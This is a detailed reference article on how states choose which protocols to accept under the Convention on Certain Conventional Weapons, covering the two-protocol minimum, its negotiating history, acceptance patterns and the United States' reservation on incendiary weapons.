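# Optional acceptance of protocols under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

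## The Convention, its protocols and the question of choice

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that bans or restricts the use in war of particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. "Conventional" weapons are those other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. States adopted the treaty in Geneva on 10 October 1980, after negotiations under the United Nations, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. In November 2026 it had 128 parties, the states that it binds. Its full title, which begins *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), gives excessive injury and indiscriminate effects as the two grounds for singling out a weapon.

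Those two grounds predate the treaty. They come from customary law, the rules that bind states because states have long treated them as law. One rule forbids weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, and the other forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which convened the expert meetings that led to the treaty, explains in its 2014 factsheet, *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, that the Convention applies these general rules to specific weapons and does not reduce a state's duties regarding other weapons. So a state that declines the Convention's rules on incendiary weapons still may not burn civilians, because the general rules continue to apply.

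The Convention is unusual in that its general treaty does not restrict any weapon. The treaty's eleven articles deal with matters such as which conflicts it covers and how states join, leave or amend it. All the restrictions are in protocols, separate agreements annexed to the Convention, each covering one kind of weapon and binding only the states that accept it. Two parties to the Convention can therefore have quite different obligations, depending on which protocols each has accepted.

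The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) distinguishes several kinds of protocol. An optional protocol adds obligations to a treaty that is already complete, as a 1966 protocol does for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A protocol to a framework treaty supplies working rules that the main treaty lacks. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, does this for a more general 1985 convention. The protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also supply its working rules. States accept each protocol separately, but they must accept at least two to join the Convention. A general treaty with protocols that states may accept or decline individually is called a modular regime.

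The Convention had three protocols in 1980, and any party may propose another. The most recent candidate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties ended a review conference in November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on them. They gave a group of government experts two years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

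### What each protocol covers

Protocol I, which is one sentence long, bans any weapon whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body.

Protocol II deals with landmines, booby-traps and similar devices, and it exists in two versions. The original of 1980 regulates their use in international armed conflicts, broadly wars between states. The Amended Protocol II of 1996 extends to civil wars and is stricter: it bans anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find, and it requires other anti-personnel mines either to destroy and deactivate themselves or to lie in marked, fenced and monitored ground, with no such alternative for mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. It stops short of a full ban on anti-personnel mines because, as UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* records, the parties could not reach consensus on one. (UNODA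 is the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Consensus means that a decision passes only if no state formally objects.)

Protocol III covers incendiary weapons, those designed primarily to set fires or burn people, such as napalm and flamethrowers. It forbids using them against civilians or dropping them from the air on a military target inside a concentration of civilians. It permits attacks on such a target with incendiary weapons delivered by other means, such as artillery, if the target is clearly separate from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions. The definition excludes munitions with only incidental incendiary effects, including smoke and illuminating rounds.

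Protocol IV bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, and bans transferring them to anyone else. It does not cover blinding as a side effect of a legitimate military use of lasers.

Protocol V covers shells, bombs and other munitions that remain after the fighting because they failed to explode or an army left them behind. It does not prohibit any weapon. The party in control of the ground must clear it, and a party that fired munitions into ground it does not control must help where feasible. Both must keep and share records of what they used. The protocol's annex of best practices is voluntary.

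| Protocol | Subject | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Non-detectable fragments | 10 October 1980 | 2 December 1983 |
| II (original) | Mines, booby-traps and other devices | 10 October 1980 | 2 December 1983 |
| II (amended) | Mines, booby-traps and other devices | 3 May 1996 | 3 December 1998 |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 10 October 1980 | 2 December 1983 |
| IV | Blinding laser weapons | 13 October 1995 | 30 July 1998 |
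| V | Explosive remnants of war | 28 November 2003 | 12 November 2006 |

A protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state accepts it. It can therefore take effect among the states that have accepted it while most of the Convention's 128 parties remain outside it. No protocol has yet been accepted by every party. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, lists 121 parties to Protocol I, the highest total, and 96 to the original Protocol II, the lowest.

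### How a state joins

Consent to be bound is a state's formal notice that it accepts a treaty or protocol as legally binding. A signature alone does not give this consent. Fifty states signed the Convention in the twelve months from April 1981 when it was open for signature, and four of them (Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam) have still not ratified it. A signatory consents by ratifying, usually after its parliament has approved. A state that did not sign during those twelve months consents by accession, which has the same legal effect as signing and ratifying but takes one step.

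To join the Convention, a state sends a document to the UN Secretary-General, who acts as depositary. A depositary keeps a treaty's papers, checks that they are in order and informs the other parties. The document must list the protocols that the state accepts. The ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*, a 2019 kit for governments thinking of joining, includes a model document. It shows the protocols in square brackets for the government to keep or strike out, with a footnote on the minimum of two. The Convention and the listed protocols bind the state six months after the deposit. The state can add protocols later. It can also withdraw from a single protocol on a year's notice, or longer if it is at war when the year ends.

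A state can also be selective by making a reservation, a statement by which it accepts a treaty but excludes or changes the effect of one of the treaty's provisions for itself. For example, a state makes a reservation if it accepts Protocol III except for one paragraph, but not if it declines the whole protocol. The difference matters in practice because international law restricts reservations to some extent. As the United Nations Treaty Collection explains, they must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and other states may object to them. No comparable restrictions apply when a state declines a protocol, because the Convention makes acceptance optional and other states have no legal act to object to.

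Amendments, which formally change a treaty's text, are also optional under the Convention. Like the original text, they enter into force only for the states that consent to them, although the United Nations Treaty Collection defines an amendment as an alteration that affects all the parties. A state that had accepted the 1980 mine rules had to give notice again to accept the 1996 version, while a state joining now can accept the newer version directly. Two versions of Protocol II are therefore in force, and some states are parties only to the old one. The parties also agreed in 2001 to extend the Convention to civil wars, and by UNODA's count 90 of the 128 have accepted that amendment.

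### Breadth and depth

Whether it is good to let states choose which protocols to accept depends on what one wants from a treaty, and two possible aims can conflict. The first is breadth, which means how many states take part and whether they include those that matter most for the problem.

A treaty can have few members and still cover most of the activity it regulates. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, which had 29 member states and the European Community when it came into force in 1989. Those members accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of the chemicals it set out to limit, so for protecting the ozone layer the treaty was already broad despite its small membership.

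The Convention's preamble expresses the wish that all states should join the Convention and its protocols, "especially the militarily significant States". The Convention does not define that phrase, and its meaning probably varies with the weapon, covering the armies that lay mines, for example, or the countries able to build blinding lasers. About two thirds of the world's states are parties, and coverage of militarily significant states is rather better. The parties include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), as well as India, Pakistan, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine. Iran, North Korea, Syria, Ethiopia and Myanmar are outside, as is Egypt, which signed on the first day but never ratified.

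However, because the general treaty restricts no weapon and states choose which protocols to join, membership of the Convention is weak evidence of which restrictions a state has accepted. A militarily significant state can be a party to the Convention without joining the one protocol that would constrain it, so breadth of participation needs to be measured separately for each protocol.

A second possible aim is depth, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define as the extent to which a treaty "requires states to depart from what they would have done in its absence". They were answering scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They replied that an orchestra short of rehearsal time can still make few mistakes by choosing easier pieces. States choose their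 treaties in much the same way, so perfect compliance with an undemanding treaty is no great achievement. A ban on a weapon that nobody intended to use has no depth, even if every state observes it.

This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what states would have done. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing as a stand-in, or projecting the earlier trend forward, and they concede that both estimates are crude. Protocol IV shows how much the choice of estimate can matter. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* presents it as an example of a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon. Measured against the situation in 1995, then, armies gave up nothing that they were doing. But the protocol was deep if some of them would otherwise have fielded blinding lasers, and shallow if none would have.

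Depth also differs between states under the same rules. A country that owns no landmines has nothing to change when it accepts Amended Protocol II, while one that relies on minefields to defend its border may have to replace or fence many of them. A long list of parties to a protocol could consist mostly of countries that had nothing to change, which is one reason to keep the two measures of breadth separate.

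Many political scientists expect a trade-off between breadth and depth. For Gilligan, a trade-off exists when a member would have to do more under the treaty if some other member were left out, because including a reluctant state softens the terms for everyone. In Gilligan's model, however, there is no such trade-off when members can take on different levels of obligation. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the idea of a trade-off too simple because depth has several dimensions.

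Making protocols optional could allow stricter rules. If a reluctant state can stay out of a protocol and still belong to the Convention, the others have less reason to weaken the protocol for its sake, and each protocol can be as strict as its supporters like. But choice could just as plausibly do damage. A government might accept the two protocols that require the least change from it, get credit for joining the Convention, and feel less pressure to accept the one that would change what its army does. Does letting states choose bring more of them in, and does it weaken what they agree to?

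The same question applies to a possible treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such a treaty would need the few states where developers build these systems to join, and those states may not all accept the same limits. Optional parts might bring them into one treaty, or might let each state accept only the limits it would have observed anyway.

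## The rule that a state must accept any two protocols

Article 17 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows a state to consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. If a treaty offers a choice between provisions, the state must also make clear which ones it accepts. Article 4(3) of the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* makes consent to each protocol "optional for each State", but sets a two-protocol minimum by requiring a state to consent to "any two or more" of them when it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession.

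### From deposit to obligation

The United States signed the Convention in April 1982, two days before the signature period ended, and announced that it might use the option in Article 4(3). In 1994 President Clinton asked the Senate to approve ratification with Protocols I and II only. The papers sent with his message include the wording for the instrument, and the selection is made entirely by the statement that "the United States consents to be bound by Protocols I and II". Clinton told senators that Protocol III's rules on incendiary weapons raised military concerns that needed more study, but a state does not have to give the depositary any reason for leaving a protocol out.

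The United States deposited its instrument on 24 March 1995, and under Article 5 the Convention and the two protocols became binding on it six months later. Article 4(4) sets no deadline for adding other protocols, and a state does not need the other parties' consent to add one. The United States added Protocol III on 21 January 2009, almost fourteen years after joining, and it took effect six months later.

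Under Article 4(5), each protocol that a state accepts becomes an integral part of the Convention for that state, so the Convention's general articles apply to that protocol too. Article 6, for example, obliges parties to teach their armed forces the rules in only the protocols they have accepted, in peacetime as well as in war. A state that has not accepted Protocol III therefore has no duty under the Convention to train its soldiers in it.

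The separate threshold of twenty acceptances for each protocol made no practical difference in 1983. According to the UN's status table for the Convention, Poland became the twentieth state to ratify on 2 June 1983. All twenty accepted all three protocols, so the protocols entered into force on the same day as the Convention. If Poland had left out Protocol III, that protocol would not have reached twenty acceptances until Norway ratified five days later. Newer protocols have started with no acceptances. Protocol V, adopted in November 2003, did not reach twenty until May 2006.

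### Why the minimum is two

The negotiators settled on optional protocols well before they settled on a minimum. At the closing meeting on 10 October 1980, the Dutch delegate Kalshoven, speaking for the member states of the European Communities, recalled that Mexico had suggested a general treaty with annexed protocols only towards the end of the last preparatory session, which finished in April 1979. According to the United Nations' French record of the meeting, *Compte rendu analytique de la 12ème séance* (1980), he also described the general treaty as one of the most difficult questions of the whole negotiation.

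When the main conference opened in September 1979, it told a working group to draft a convention with "optional protocols or clauses" attached, according to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980). States would therefore have some choice, but how much they would have to accept to join was still undecided. The group ran out of time in 1979, and 76 states returned to Geneva the following September to finish.

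Delegations were still divided over the minimum when the working group adopted its report on 3 October 1980, a week before the conference ended. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference Working Group on a General Treaty* (1980) records in two sentences that several delegations had proposed that each party accept at least two protocols, and that others had found this unacceptable. It does not identify the delegations on either side, give their reasons, or indicate whether the objectors thought two was too many or too few.

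At least one government, the United States, had suggested making all three protocols compulsory. *Prohibitions and Restrictions on the Use of Conventional Weapons* (Levie 1994), an article by an American scholar of the law of war, cites the US delegation's own report for this. No comparable evidence identifies the states that wanted an entirely free choice, though the working group's instructions make it likely that some did.

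The compromise was probably reached in the six days after the working group's report. An addendum to that report, dated 9 October, contains a draft of the convention, and the conference adopted the final text the next evening. The conference made decisions by general agreement, so the delegations that had called a minimum of two protocols unacceptable must have decided not to block the text.

There is no record of why they gave way, and the omission is partly deliberate. The working group's chairman, Antonio de Icaza of Mexico, explained that the report left out the issues behind each dispute so as not to complicate the talks. Roach, a US Navy lawyer on the American delegation, writes in *Certain Conventional Weapons Convention* that there is "hardly any meaningful public record" of the negotiations. According to Roach, records exist for the twelve plenary meetings, but the real bargaining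 took place in private talks and in working groups that left only their chairmen's short reports.

This evidence does not readily explain why the United States opposed letting states choose among the protocols. By Roach's account, it entered the talks as a holding action and spent the 1980 session trying to prevent another. A government with those aims might be expected to favour free choice, which would let it decline any protocol it disliked. The mine protocol may explain the American position, though this is a guess. The State Department later described that protocol to the Senate as essentially a Western proposal that mostly codified what Western armies already did, so a compulsory package would have bound other armies to rules that required little change from the United States. The United States lost the argument, and fifteen years later it used the free choice it had opposed.

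The reason for choosing two is better documented, though only at second hand. According to Levie, the fear was that many states would ratify the Convention with only Protocol I, the ban on undetectable fragments, and then claim the status of parties. Nobody opposed that protocol because nobody wanted the weapon. Mexico, which with Switzerland had proposed an earlier and different version of the ban in 1976, told the closing meeting that probably not one such weapon existed anywhere in the world.

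With three protocols on offer, a minimum of one would have let a state join by giving up only a weapon that did not exist, and a minimum of three would have left no choice. A minimum of two left states a choice but required each one that joined to accept the mine rules, the incendiary rules, or both. It was therefore a small guarantee of depth, in the sense used in the previous section.

Levie concluded that the fear had been unwarranted, because 29 of the 31 states that had joined by the start of 1992 had accepted all three protocols, one more than the rule required. The exceptions were Benin and France. (Levie says France declined Protocol I, but the UN's table shows that it declined Protocol III, which it accepted in 2002.) This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rule prevented states from joining with Protocol I alone, and the list of members can't show how many would have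 liked to. The states that joined in the first decade were also probably the keenest. By the UN's table, 38 of today's 128 parties lack at least one of the original three protocols.

In those last weeks, delegates also argued about a condition that would have affected breadth far more. Some wanted the treaty to enter into force only after the five permanent members of the Security Council had joined. Others refused to give those five any special status. The chairman offered to name them in the preamble and let any twenty states bring the treaty into force. The final text keeps the threshold of twenty states and mentions only "militarily significant States". The United States was the last of the five to ratify. If the condition had survived and the five had joined when they did, the Convention would have entered into force in September 1995, almost twelve years later than it did.

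### What counts towards two

Article 4(3) refers to the protocols annexed to the Convention and does not limit them to the three that existed in 1980. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, reads it accordingly. A note to the UN's table lists Protocol IV, Amended Protocol II and Protocol V, and confirms that states may use them to meet the minimum. (The note misquotes the article, running its opening into the end of Article 4(4) so that the words "any two or more" drop out, but an earlier sentence in the same note gives the requirement correctly.)

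Ten states have depended on this reading. Cameroon, which joined in 2006, and the Dominican Republic, which joined in 2010, accepted none of the original three protocols. Eight others, including South Korea and Türkiye, accepted only one of the three, so each needed a newer protocol to reach two.

Monaco, one of the eight, shows that a protocol can count toward the required two before it enters into force. It acceded in August 1997 with Protocol I and Amended Protocol II. The amended protocol did not enter into force until December 1998, so for most of 1998 Monaco was a party to the Convention with only one protocol binding on it. This fits the wording of Article 4(3), which requires a state to consent to two protocols but does not require them to be in force. The first states to ratify also consented to protocols that were not yet in force, since none was in 1982.

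The minimum has become much easier to meet because later protocols count toward it. In 1980 a state could accept all three protocols or any two of them, which made four possible selections, each covering mines, incendiary weapons or both. With five protocols there are 26, and some cover neither. A government can now join with Protocols I and IV, which ban a weapon that probably did not exist and another that no army had used. It then has no duties under the Convention regarding mines, incendiary weapons or the clearance of unexploded shells. The parties could have raised the minimum when they added protocols, but the text still requires only two. If Levie is right about the rule's purpose, the rule stopped serving it once states could count Protocol IV toward the minimum.

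It is less clear whether the original Protocol II and Amended Protocol II would be enough on their own, because they could be counted as two protocols or as two versions of one. Official practice mostly treats them as two. The depositary's note includes the amended version among the protocols that count towards the minimum, and UNODA counts the parties to each version separately. Each version also requires its own notice of consent. However, the ICRC kit says that governments must accept at least two of the Convention's five protocols, and there are five only if the two versions count as one. The kit's model instrument for new members includes the amended version but not the original.

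The wording of Article 4(3) probably allows a state to count the original and amended mine rules as its two protocols. This is also consistent with the article's purpose, since a state that accepts both sets of rules has taken on more than a ban on a weapon that does not exist. But hardly any government would need to rely on this reading. One that is willing to accept the amended mine rules can remove the doubt by also accepting Protocol I, which places no practical burden on it.

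### Leaving, and falling below two

The general law on leaving treaties is also all or nothing. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state that uses a treaty's withdrawal clause must leave the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. Article 9 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons provides otherwise by letting a party denounce (formally withdraw from) one protocol and keep the others. A party that denounces the Convention itself leaves every protocol too.

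The longer notice required in wartime lasts until the conflict or occupation ends, and in any case until all the people protected by the law of war have been released and returned. A government therefore cannot start a war and then drop the mine rules partway through. A state that leaves is still responsible for what it did while it was bound.

Article 9 does not cover a state that drops below the minimum of two protocols. On the wording, a government that joins with Protocols I and III seems free to denounce Protocol III later and remain a party with Protocol I alone. The minimum applies "at the time of the deposit", and no article applies it again later. The right to denounce "any" protocol has no exception for a state that has only two. The drafters did consider how withdrawal from the Convention relates to withdrawal from a protocol, since they provided that leaving the Convention means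 leaving every protocol. But they did not provide that a party with fewer than two protocols leaves the Convention.

Article 55 of the Vienna Convention offers some support by analogy. It says that a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, so a condition for starting is not automatically a condition for continuing. Article 55 does not settle the matter, though, because it concerns whether the treaty as a whole survives rather than whether one state remains a party.

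The case against the literal reading rests on purpose and good faith. A government could join with two protocols while planning to keep only the harmless one. In peacetime this would take about eighteen months, with six to become a party and twelve of notice to leave the other protocol. The state would then have the kind of membership that the minimum was supposed to prevent. Other parties could fairly call that an abuse, but the Convention gives them no way to expel the state. On the same literal reading, a party could even denounce all its protocols and remain a member bound by no weapons rules, while keeping its seat at the meetings that decide on new ones.

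So far this question is theoretical. The UN's table shows no denunciation of the Convention or of any of the three original protocols. A government that wanted to leave one protocol could also avoid the question by accepting another on the day it gave notice. The new protocol would bind it after six months and the old one would lapse after twelve, so it would never have fewer than two. It could therefore replace a demanding protocol with one that requires nothing of its army.

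## Which states accepted which protocols, and why

Falling below two protocols has remained a theoretical problem partly because so few states are close to two. Even the least widely accepted protocol, the original Protocol II, has 96 parties, which is three quarters of the Convention's 128. The latest totals from UNODA are:

| Text | Parties | Convention parties without it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol I (non-detectable fragments) | 121 | 7 |
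| Original Protocol II (mines) | 96 | 32 |
| Amended Protocol II (mines) | 107 | 21 |
| Protocol III (incendiary weapons) | 117 | 11 |
| Protocol IV (blinding lasers) | 111 | 17 |
| Protocol V (explosive remnants of war) | 99 | 29 |
| 2001 amendment extending the Convention to civil wars | 90 | 38 |

The state-by-state count below shows how many protocols each state has accepted, which the totals above do not. The result depends on how one treats the two versions of Protocol II, the mine rules. The count treats them as one subject because they cover the same kind of weapon, which makes five subjects in all. The figures come from matching the UN's status table, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, against the UN's separate lists for the newer protocols.

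| Subjects accepted | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 85 | China, France, India, Russia, United States |
| Four | 18 | Japan, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Serbia |
| Three | 20 | Israel, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye |
| Two | 5 | Burundi, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi, Monaco, Morocco |

Few parties accept only the minimum that the Convention allows. Two thirds have accepted rules on every subject, and only 4 per cent have accepted rules on just two. In this second group, Burundi and Côte d'Ivoire have accepted the original mine rules and Protocol V. Malawi has accepted Protocol I and the original mine rules, Monaco has accepted Protocol I and the amended mine rules, and Morocco has accepted both versions of the mine rules and Protocol IV.

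Published tables differ on a few states. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties* leaves Protocol IV blank for Benin, but the United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*, the official list in French, dates Benin's acceptance to 27 September 2019. Some older lists also omit the United Kingdom from Protocol V. The British government put that protocol before Parliament in November 2023, as the UK Government's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023) shows, and the United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux restes explosifs de guerre* dates the UK's acceptance to 13 May 2024. Since then, all five permanent members of the Security Council have been bound by rules on every subject the protocols cover, as have India, Pakistan and Ukraine.

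States that joined later have been more selective. Of the 93 that joined before the parties adopted Protocol V in November 2003, 70 (75 per cent) have now accepted a protocol on each of the five subjects, compared with 15 of the 35 (43 per cent) that joined afterwards. Early members have had longer to add protocols, but later ones could have accepted them all when they joined. One possible explanation is that the keenest states joined first.

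### Where the gaps are

The 43 states with incomplete selections are missing 73 acceptances in total: 29 of Protocol V, 17 of Protocol IV, 11 of Protocol III, nine of the mine rules and seven of Protocol I.

Of the 18 states that have accepted protocols on all but one subject, 14 lack Protocol V, including Japan and Mexico. Inertia probably explains some of this. Twenty of the 29 states outside Protocol V joined the Convention before the protocol existed, so accepting it would take a second decision and often a second vote in parliament. Acceptances rose from 26 in November 2006, according to a United Nations record of the parties' review conference that month, to 74 by the end of 2010, but only 12 states have accepted since the start of 2015. Inertia cannot explain the other nine states, which include Türkiye, Singapore and Algeria, because they joined the Convention when Protocol V was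 already open for acceptance and did not accept it.

Twenty-one parties to the Convention have not accepted Amended Protocol II, which contains the stricter rules on mines. Nine of them have accepted neither version of Protocol II: Algeria, Antigua and Barbuda, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Palestine, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The other 12, including Mexico and Cuba, have accepted only the original version. Staying out of the amended version does not always mean that a state wants to keep its mines. Mexico, for example, has joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which is stricter on those weapons than Amended Protocol II.

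Acceptance did not always mean immediate change. Amended Protocol II let states put off some of its technical requirements for nine years, and its total of 107 parties includes states that did so. According to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*, China deferred requirements on detectability and self-destruction, and Belarus deferred one on self-destruction. Hungary refused the deferral and promised to destroy its whole stockpile of anti-personnel mines by the end of 2000.

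The eleven states that have not accepted Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, are Burundi, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, the Dominican Republic, Israel, Malawi, Monaco, Morocco, South Korea, Türkiye and Turkmenistan. Each of them has also not accepted the rules on at least one other subject. If the rules on incendiary weapons were the only serious obstacle to full acceptance, one would expect some of these states to have accepted everything else.

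The eleven probably have different reasons. Monaco has no air force, so a limit on dropping incendiary bombs would not affect it. Israel, South Korea and Türkiye have large air forces and have prepared for wars in which they might use them close to towns. Avoiding limits on their air forces is a plausible reason for those three to stay out, although none has given it in a statement filed with the UN.

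Some states accepted protocols they considered too weak. When China signed in 1981, it complained that the mine rules did too little to restrict an aggressor on its victim's territory, and that Protocol III gave soldiers no protection from incendiary weapons. It accepted both protocols the following year. The Holy See joined in 1997 with all the protocols then available, while calling the changes to the mine rules "insufficient and inadequate". It said it was joining to support a complete ban. The Holy See had no mines to give up, so its acceptance was a way of encouraging other states.

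### How much the harmless protocol explains

Protocol I has the most parties of any protocol and requires the least of them. In the papers that President Clinton sent the Senate in 1994, the State Department reported that the United States had no weapons designed to wound with undetectable fragments and no interest in acquiring any. It knew of no Western armed forces that had them either. It advised that the ban "in no way constrains U.S. military options". Accepting Protocol I is therefore very weak evidence that a state was willing to give anything up.

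Nearly all parties to Protocol I accepted it along with other protocols, so its high total should not be attributed mainly to how little it restricts armies. Of its 121 parties, 115 have also accepted Protocol III, which restricts a weapon that armies have used on a large scale. If states chose protocols strictly by how little each restricted their armies, Protocol III would have far fewer parties than Protocol I. It has only four fewer, and it has six more than Protocol IV, which bans a weapon that no army had used.

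Bahrain, Burundi, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, the Dominican Republic, Morocco and Senegal have not accepted Protocol I. None of them has given the UN a reason, and a military one is hard to imagine. Of the 17 states that have not accepted Protocol IV, 16 joined the Convention after the protocol was adopted, so they could have accepted it when they joined. Jordan joined six days after the adoption, and Uganda and Togo within two months, probably because of decisions they had made earlier. For most of the others, a cautious guess is that somebody prepared the papers from an incomplete list or saw no need to accept a protocol on a weapon the country would never own.

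Protocol I does seem to have mattered for states that accepted only the minimum when they joined. Sixteen states joined with rules on exactly two subjects, and for 11 of them Protocol I was one of the two. France, Israel, the United States, South Korea, Turkmenistan, Monaco and Malawi combined it with mine rules. Benin, Jordan, Gabon and Palestine combined it with Protocol III. Each of these states met the two-protocol requirement by accepting one protocol that probably constrained it, along with Protocol I, which almost certainly did not. If Protocol I had not counted, they would have had to accept rules on another subject or stay out of the Convention.

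### The United States and incendiary weapons

The United States has explained its choices more fully than any other state, because its president must persuade the Senate to consent before ratifying a treaty. When the country signed in 1982, it reserved the right to leave out a protocol, and to attach reservations so that the rules would fit what it called "humanitarian and military requirements". It left out Protocol III in 1995, then accepted it with a reservation in 2009.

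Government departments reviewed the convention for twelve years after the United States signed it. By 1994 Congress had urged ratification in two successive defence acts. In its report to President Clinton that year, the State Department assessed the protocols largely by their effect on American forces. It considered Protocol I unobjectionable and thought that accepting the original mine rules would put the United States in a better position to press for stronger ones at the upcoming review conference.

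Protocol III was the difficult one to accept, although the department thought that most of it applied existing principles to incendiary weapons and that it added few new restrictions. The most significant of these, Article 2(2), bans air attacks with incendiary weapons against targets among civilians. The worry was that American aircraft might one day need to burn out a chemical or biological weapons facility, because intense heat might destroy its contents, while ordinary explosives could scatter them over people living nearby.

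In *Senate Executive Report 104-1*, dated 22 March 1995, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval of the Convention with Protocols I and II alone, and the United States deposited its instrument two days later. Within eight months of the Convention taking effect for the United States, the parties had adopted both Protocol IV and the amended mine rules. If Protocol III had been compulsory, the United States would probably not have been a party by then. This is the clearest evidence in the record that letting states choose protocols brought in a militarily significant state sooner. It is not conclusive, because the Convention has no article on reservations and the government might have accepted a compulsory Protocol III with a reservation once it had worked one out.

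In January 1997 Clinton sent Protocol III to the Senate together with Protocol IV and the amended mine rules. In its covering report, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997), the State Department said that the military concerns had "now been fully addressed". The protocol had not changed, but the government had drafted a reservation that would allow incendiary attacks on military targets among civilians where commanders judged that other weapons would do more harm. The department added that, with the proposed conditions, all three protocols were consistent with existing American military practice.

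The Senate approved the mine rules first, on 20 May 1999, and the United States accepted them four days later. It did not accept the other two protocols for another decade. For the years after 1997, slow Senate business is a more likely explanation than the military disadvantages of accepting Protocol III, because Protocol IV was delayed just as long and Clinton had told senators that American forces did not need blinding lasers. In August 2007 the State and Defense Departments wrote jointly to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to ask for prompt ratification (Senate Foreign Relations Committee 2008). The Senate approved the outstanding protocols in September 2008, and the United States accepted Protocols III, IV and V together on 21 January 2009.

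The US reservation on incendiary weapons changed between the 1997 draft and the final version. Under the draft, an incendiary attack had to be expected to cause "fewer casualties and less collateral damage" than the alternatives. The final version, printed in the Senate's resolution in the Congressional Record (2008), replaces "and" with "and/or", so read literally, an attack could qualify on either ground alone. It also adds a commitment to take all feasible precautions to confine the fire to the military target and limit harm to civilians. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves Pacts Regulating Conventional Arms*, the Bush administration recommended the reservation, and senators attached none to Protocol IV.

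The US reservation applies to the two rules in Protocol III that go beyond general law. Article 2(2) bans air attack with incendiary weapons, and Article 2(3) allows other incendiary weapons only if the target is clearly separated from civilians and the attacker takes precautions. The reservation replaces both rules with the attacker's own comparison between weapons.

Sixteen European states, ten of them NATO allies of the United States at the time, objected to the US reservation to Protocol III. Germany wrote that the reservation would leave a military commander to decide whether the rules applied at all. Finland pointed out that the United States had kept the duty to take precautions but dropped the requirement of clear separation. The Netherlands considered the exception in Article 2(3) a negotiated compromise that a state could not widen on its own. Belgium thought the reservation could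 leave the protocol without any useful effect. Nearly all sixteen states added that their objection would not prevent the protocol from applying between them and the United States.

American officials had meanwhile given a much narrower explanation of the reservation's purpose. Denmark and the United Kingdom both reported assurances that it concerned targets such as biological weapons facilities, where only great heat would destroy the toxins. Denmark welcomed the assurance but still objected. The United Kingdom objected if the reservation meant what its words suggested, but not if the narrower explanation was correct.

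Allowing incendiary weapons to be used to destroy biological weapons makes sense on humanitarian grounds. A rule that forces an air force to either leave a store of anthrax intact or blow it across a city doesn't protect anyone. But the US reservation does not mention biological weapons or great heat, although the government could have limited it to that case. The United States therefore joined Protocol III without giving up the option that had kept it out for almost fourteen years.

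### France and Israel

France ratified the Convention in March 1988 with Protocols I and II, accepted Protocol IV and the amended mine rules in the summer of 1998, and added Protocol III on 18 July 2002, more than 14 years after ratification. The UN's table does not give a reason for the delay, but two declarations that France made in 2002 suggest what its concerns were. In one, France accepted the rules on condition that they do not imply that incendiary weapons launched from aircraft are more likely to hit indiscriminately than others. In the other, it treated a physical barrier between target and civilians as enough to make the two "clearly separated".

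The British government had made nearly the same point about aircraft when it accepted Protocol III in 1995. Three of the five permanent members of the Security Council disliked the special rule for air attack. France and the United Kingdom accepted the rule but disputed its reasoning, while the United States claimed a right to depart from it. France was one of the states that objected to the American reservation, arguing that it excluded the ban in one paragraph of the protocol and altered the exception in the next.

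Israel joined the convention on 22 March 1995, two days before the United States, and both initially accepted only Protocols I and II. On 30 October 2000, Israel accepted Protocol IV and Amended Protocol II, on mines. Unlike the United States, it has never accepted Protocol III or Protocol V.

Israel has not told the UN why it has not accepted Protocol III, but its record on the mine rules suggests that the omission is deliberate. Its statement on Amended Protocol II goes through that protocol article by article and reserves the right to use certain explosive devices to destroy food or drink that enemy forces are likely to use. Israel could have tried a reservation to Protocol III too, and since 2009 it has had the American reservation as a model, but it has preferred to accept no obligation under the protocol.

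### First step or lasting way round

These histories support two opposite readings of letting states choose protocols. Choice may lead to fuller commitment, because a state that accepts only some protocols at first gets used to the Convention, sees that it can live with the rules, and accepts more. Or it may let a state remain a party while permanently avoiding the protocols that would burden it most.

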